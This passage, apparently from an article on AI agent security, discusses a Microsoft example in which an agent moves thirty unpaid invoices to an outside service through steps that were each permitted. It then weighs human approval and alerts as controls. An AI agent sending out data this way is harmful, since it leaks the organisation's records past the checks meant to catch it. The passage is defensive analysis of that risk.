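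That would have been difficult in Microsoft's example, because every step was permitted. The team had approved the tool, the analyst was entitled to see the invoices, and the service was on the list of allowed destinations. Microsoft therefore recommends limiting an agent's autonomy as well as its permissions, with human approval for high-impact actions and alerts for unusual ones. Approval interrupts the work and helps only if the person can see what the agent is about to send. An analyst who sees only a request to check a supplier's bank details will probably approve it, but might refuse if shown that the request includes thirty unpaid invoices.
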